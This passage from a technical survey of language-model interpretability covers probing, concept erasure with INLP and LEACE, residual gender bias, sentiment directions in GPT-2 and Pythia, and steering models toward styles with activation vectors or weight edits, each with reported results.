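| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
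| Subject number | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Keeping the property constant lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points across all four encoders. Much of the information evidently came from the pre-trained word vectors, since accuracy was far lower when the encoders started from random ones. Even with random vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task.

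The sets were not perfectly uniform, because the automatic rules for sorting sentences agreed with the standard labels only 88% to 89% of the time. A synthetic experiment avoids this weakness. The encoder had to compare the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders kept less of this information, so irrelevant properties may survive partly because the encoder has spare capacity.

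These encoders were LSTMs and sums of word vectors, trained for a narrow task. Formality is more useful to a language model, because a formal opening makes formal words more likely later. The study therefore does not suggest that language models make no use of formality.

### Erasing a property and watching the output

If a model uses a property, removing it from the vectors should change what the model does. One way to remove it is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

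*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied INLP to BERT's last layer and had the model predict words from the altered vectors. BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before the intervention. Any large change to the vectors might lower accuracy, so a control run removed the same number of directions as INLP had, but chosen at random. All accuracies below are in percent.

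| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
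| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its pre-training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions.

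The result for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the vectors. The control also matches only the number of directions, not how much the vectors vary along them, so the random directions may contain less information of any kind.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that how accurately a probe predicts a property does not correlate with how important the property is to the model. The rank correlation was only about 0.09, but they tested six properties, too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. Belinkov cites a study by Charles Lovering and colleagues that used description length instead of accuracy and found that the more easily a probe could extract a property, the more closely the model's predictions followed it.

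### When no linear probe can succeed

INLP needs many rounds because each classifier finds only part of the information to be removed. Linear removal is complete when no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that this happens if and only if all classes have the same average vector.

The first half of the proof assumes that formal and informal sentences have the same average vector. A linear probe's average score for a class is the score it gives to the class's average vector, so both classes have the same average score. Because the logistic loss is convex, spreading scores around their average cannot lower the average loss, so giving every sentence the same score would do at least as well. The second half assumes that the average vectors differ. Starting from the best constant guess, a probe can then lower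 its loss by giving a small weight to the difference between them.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d],

where *d* is the difference of means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Each embedding moves along *d*, but a weighted sum of all its entries determines how far. In the four-sentence example, the weights Σ⁻¹d are (1, −1). The formula subtracts 2 from the first entry of the formal sentences and adds 2 to that of the informal ones:

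| Sentence | Original | After LEACE | After projecting out *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal apology | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Formal request | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Informal apology | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Informal request | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both methods remove formality completely here, but LEACE keeps the content in the first entry. The average squared change is 4 for LEACE, compared with 5 for the simple projection.

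The condition also explains a result in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection to remove the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of other words less.

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 tags, changing one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some of the information, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses parts of speech. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because the method removes so little else. Linear probes for parts of speech do best in earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to read is not necessarily the layer where it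 matters most.

Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so to erase a property from every layer, the researchers fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the altered vectors on, fit it to the second, and so on. Doing this for parts of speech in LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. An older linear method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, so using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. However, parts of speech affect almost every word, and *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower concepts, of which formality would be one.

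### How erasure can mislead

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe's direction usually contains more than the intended property. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough to classify every example. A probe trained to keep the classes as far apart as possible will also use a correlated feature if that feature helps with the examples closest to the boundary.

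This damage occurs in the model that passes on only the second entry, which is originally 1 for both apologies. Projecting out the trained formality probe's weight vector, (1.92, −1.03), changes that entry to 2.03 for the formal apology and 0.36 for the informal one. The model's output now depends on formality, which it didn't before. A second round of INLP sets every vector to (0, 0), which destroys the output. Under amnesic probing, that loss would count as evidence that the model had used formality.

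Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that should not have relied on the property being removed. One was trained to predict sentiment from tweets written by people of only one race, so removing race with INLP should not have affected it. But when race and sentiment were correlated in the data given to INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset, a classifier that had not used sentence length came to depend on it after a few rounds of INLP, just as its accuracy began to drop.

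Correlated properties are also a problem for LEACE, even though it does not train a probe. In the earlier example of business and sport, 80% of the formal sentences but only 20% of the informal ones are about business. A direction with a value of 1 for business and 0 for sport therefore averages 0.8 for formal sentences and 0.2 for informal ones. LEACE has to make these averages equal. If it does this by removing the topic information, it damages something the model may need. If it keeps the topic information, informal sentences must end up 0.6 higher than formal ones on the same topic, so anyone who knows the topic can still work out the formality.

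He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove the general form of this conflict for linear predictions and measure it in four image encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. In all four encoders, the attribute that LEACE was meant to erase was still detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute. For formality, matched pairs avoid the conflict.

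### What remains after gender erasure

Whether a property seems to have been erased depends on the classifier used to test for it. *Null It Out* tried to remove gender from word vectors in 35 rounds of linear erasure, which lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP classifier still reached 85.0%. The later layers of a language model can also compute nonlinear functions, so they might still use what linear erasure leaves behind. An unchanged output after linear erasure therefore does not alone prove that the model never used the property.

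In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) recommend adding measures that involve no training. They labelled words such as "captain" and "lipstick" masculine or feminine by their position along a gender direction in BERT's vectors, then used another linear method, RLACE, to erase gender from those vectors.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 99.95% | 48.7% |
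| Association with career or family words (effect size) | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours | 0.638 | 0.601 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that much of the bias remains and that the probe failed to detect it. The last two measures show that the erasure left most similarities between words intact, but it is less clear that gender causes those similarities. "Lipstick" and "skirts", both on the feminine list, would probably be close together even in vectors that had never represented gender. The probe's near-perfect accuracy before the erasure is unsurprising, since the labels came from a direction in the same vectors.

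Another test is whether erasing a concept makes decisions fairer. *LEACE* erases gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then predicts each person's profession from them. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158. The conflict that He and colleagues describe may explain this, because gender can remain readable among people in the same profession even if it is hidden overall. *Null It Out* tries to prevent this by training each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

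### Removing sentiment from GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that affects a model's judgment of sentiment. Their models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had at most 2.8 billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest. They generated one-line film reviews from a template with an adjective and a verb that were either both positive or both negative. From the adjectives' vectors they computed a direction in five ways:

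- the difference of means
- the weights of a logistic regression
- the line between two clusters found without labels
- the direction of greatest variation
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until exchanging values along it changes the model's predicted word as much as possible

In the first layer of GPT-2, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. To test the directions' effects, the researchers paired texts of opposite sentiment and replaced one text's value along a direction with the other's. The table shows the percentage of cases in which this reversed Pythia-1.4b's sentiment classification, using the best layer for each method. The right-hand column uses phrases from the film reviews in SST.

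| Direction | Template reviews | SST phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Difference of means | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Two clusters | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Greatest variation | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The logistic-regression direction had far more effect than a random one, so the probe found something that the model uses. But DAS reversed three times as many judgments on SST, even though it was also trained only on template reviews. A direction that is good for reading sentiment is not necessarily the one that most influences the output.

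Tigges and colleagues then removed the DAS direction from Pythia-2.8b while it classified SST reviews. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Since chance is 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

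Removing the direction at the commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. Commas carry no sentiment of their own, so the model must have stored sentiment from the surrounding words there. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, and it seems to matter more over longer distances. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, they found that the full stop had 0.29 times as much influence as the phrase before it when the story continued immediately, but 1.15 times as much when 22 irrelevant tokens followed.

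The 76% does not measure how much the model depends on what a probe finds, because the removed direction was found with DAS rather than a probe. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could be split into several more specific ones that the model uses in different sentiment tasks.

### Adding a style

Unlike erasure, which removes a direction, steering adds one. It worked in the earlier experiments on slang and tone, but language models did most of the judging. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had people judge steering toward six emotional tones: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

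Researchers ran about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments through the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and averaged the vectors for each emotion at each layer. The style vector *v* for joy, for example, is the average for joy minus the mean of the averages for the other categories. As the model generated text, they added *v*, multiplied by a strength λ, to the vectors at every layer.

The researchers varied the steering strength λ from 0 to 0.35, and 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of the texts' emotional intensity and comprehensibility. A λ of about 0.15 reliably intensified the target emotion while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect varied widely between emotions. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in the ratings associated with steering after setting aside other known sources, was 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear but only 0.042 for surprise. A lack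 of examples does not explain the weak result for surprise, which had 5,839 comments, while disgust and fear had fewer than 900 each.

Automatic ratings of text quality correlated with human ratings at 0.776 on average, but the correlation ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. How well an automatic judge can substitute for people therefore depends on the condition.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, build a style permanently into a model's weights. They ran 10,000 instructions through a model with and without a prompt asking for a style such as "poetic", averaged the differences between the vectors and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction *r*. They then changed each weight matrix *W* that writes to the model's internal vectors:

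W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

This edit multiplies the part of each layer's output that lies along *r* by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit slightly more than doubled that part. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B over eight styles. GPT-4 scored quality out of 10 and judged whether each answer followed the style.

| Method | Answers in the requested style | Quality |
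|---|---|---|
| No style control | 0% | 7.89 |
| Style prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 82% | 7.71 |
| Weight edit, best α | 95% | 7.13 |
| Weight edit, α = 1.0 | 45% | 5.23 |

A single direction was enough to produce the requested style in most answers, but it somewhat lowered their quality. In Xu and Sheng's averages, a prompt followed styles better than the edit did, although they write the opposite. The edit did better only when they combined two styles, such as pessimistic and poetic. The low quality at α = 1.0 is puzzling, because they attribute damage to edits that are too strong and this one was weaker than the best ones. The eight styles include Chinese and French, which are languages, and concise and verbose, which are largely about length, so the average provides little evidence about formality in particular.

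### What successful steering proves

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction and that changing the activations along it is enough to change the style of the output. But the model may not use that direction to produce the style when it isn't being steered.

Steering can change a text's formality through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, because it can push vectors beyond their usual range. Suppose a later hidden unit outputs max(0, s − 10), where *s* is the value along the steering direction, and a positive output makes formal words more likely. If *s* stays between −5 and 5 in ordinary text, the unit always outputs 0 there and doesn't affect formality. Adding 12 to a sentence with *s* = 3 raises *s* to 15 and the unit's output to 5, which makes the text more formal.

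A model may also have several ways to produce the same style. A direction computed from a style prompt, as in Xu and Sheng's method, might represent the instruction to write poetically. Adding it could then work much like the prompt, whereas a model continuing an existing poem might rely on the rhythm and vocabulary of the earlier lines. Xu and Sheng also chose the layer for each direction by how well it changed the style of the output, which makes it harder to tell whether the model normally uses that direction.

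Swapping values between real texts, as Tigges and colleagues did, is a better test of normal use because each value along the direction occurs naturally. For formality, a researcher could take two matched letters, one formal and one informal, replace the formal letter's value along the direction with the informal letter's, and compare the continuations. Removing the direction while the model continues ordinary formal letters would test whether the model depends on it. If the continuations stayed just as formal, the model would not need the direction, even if adding it made informal letters formal.
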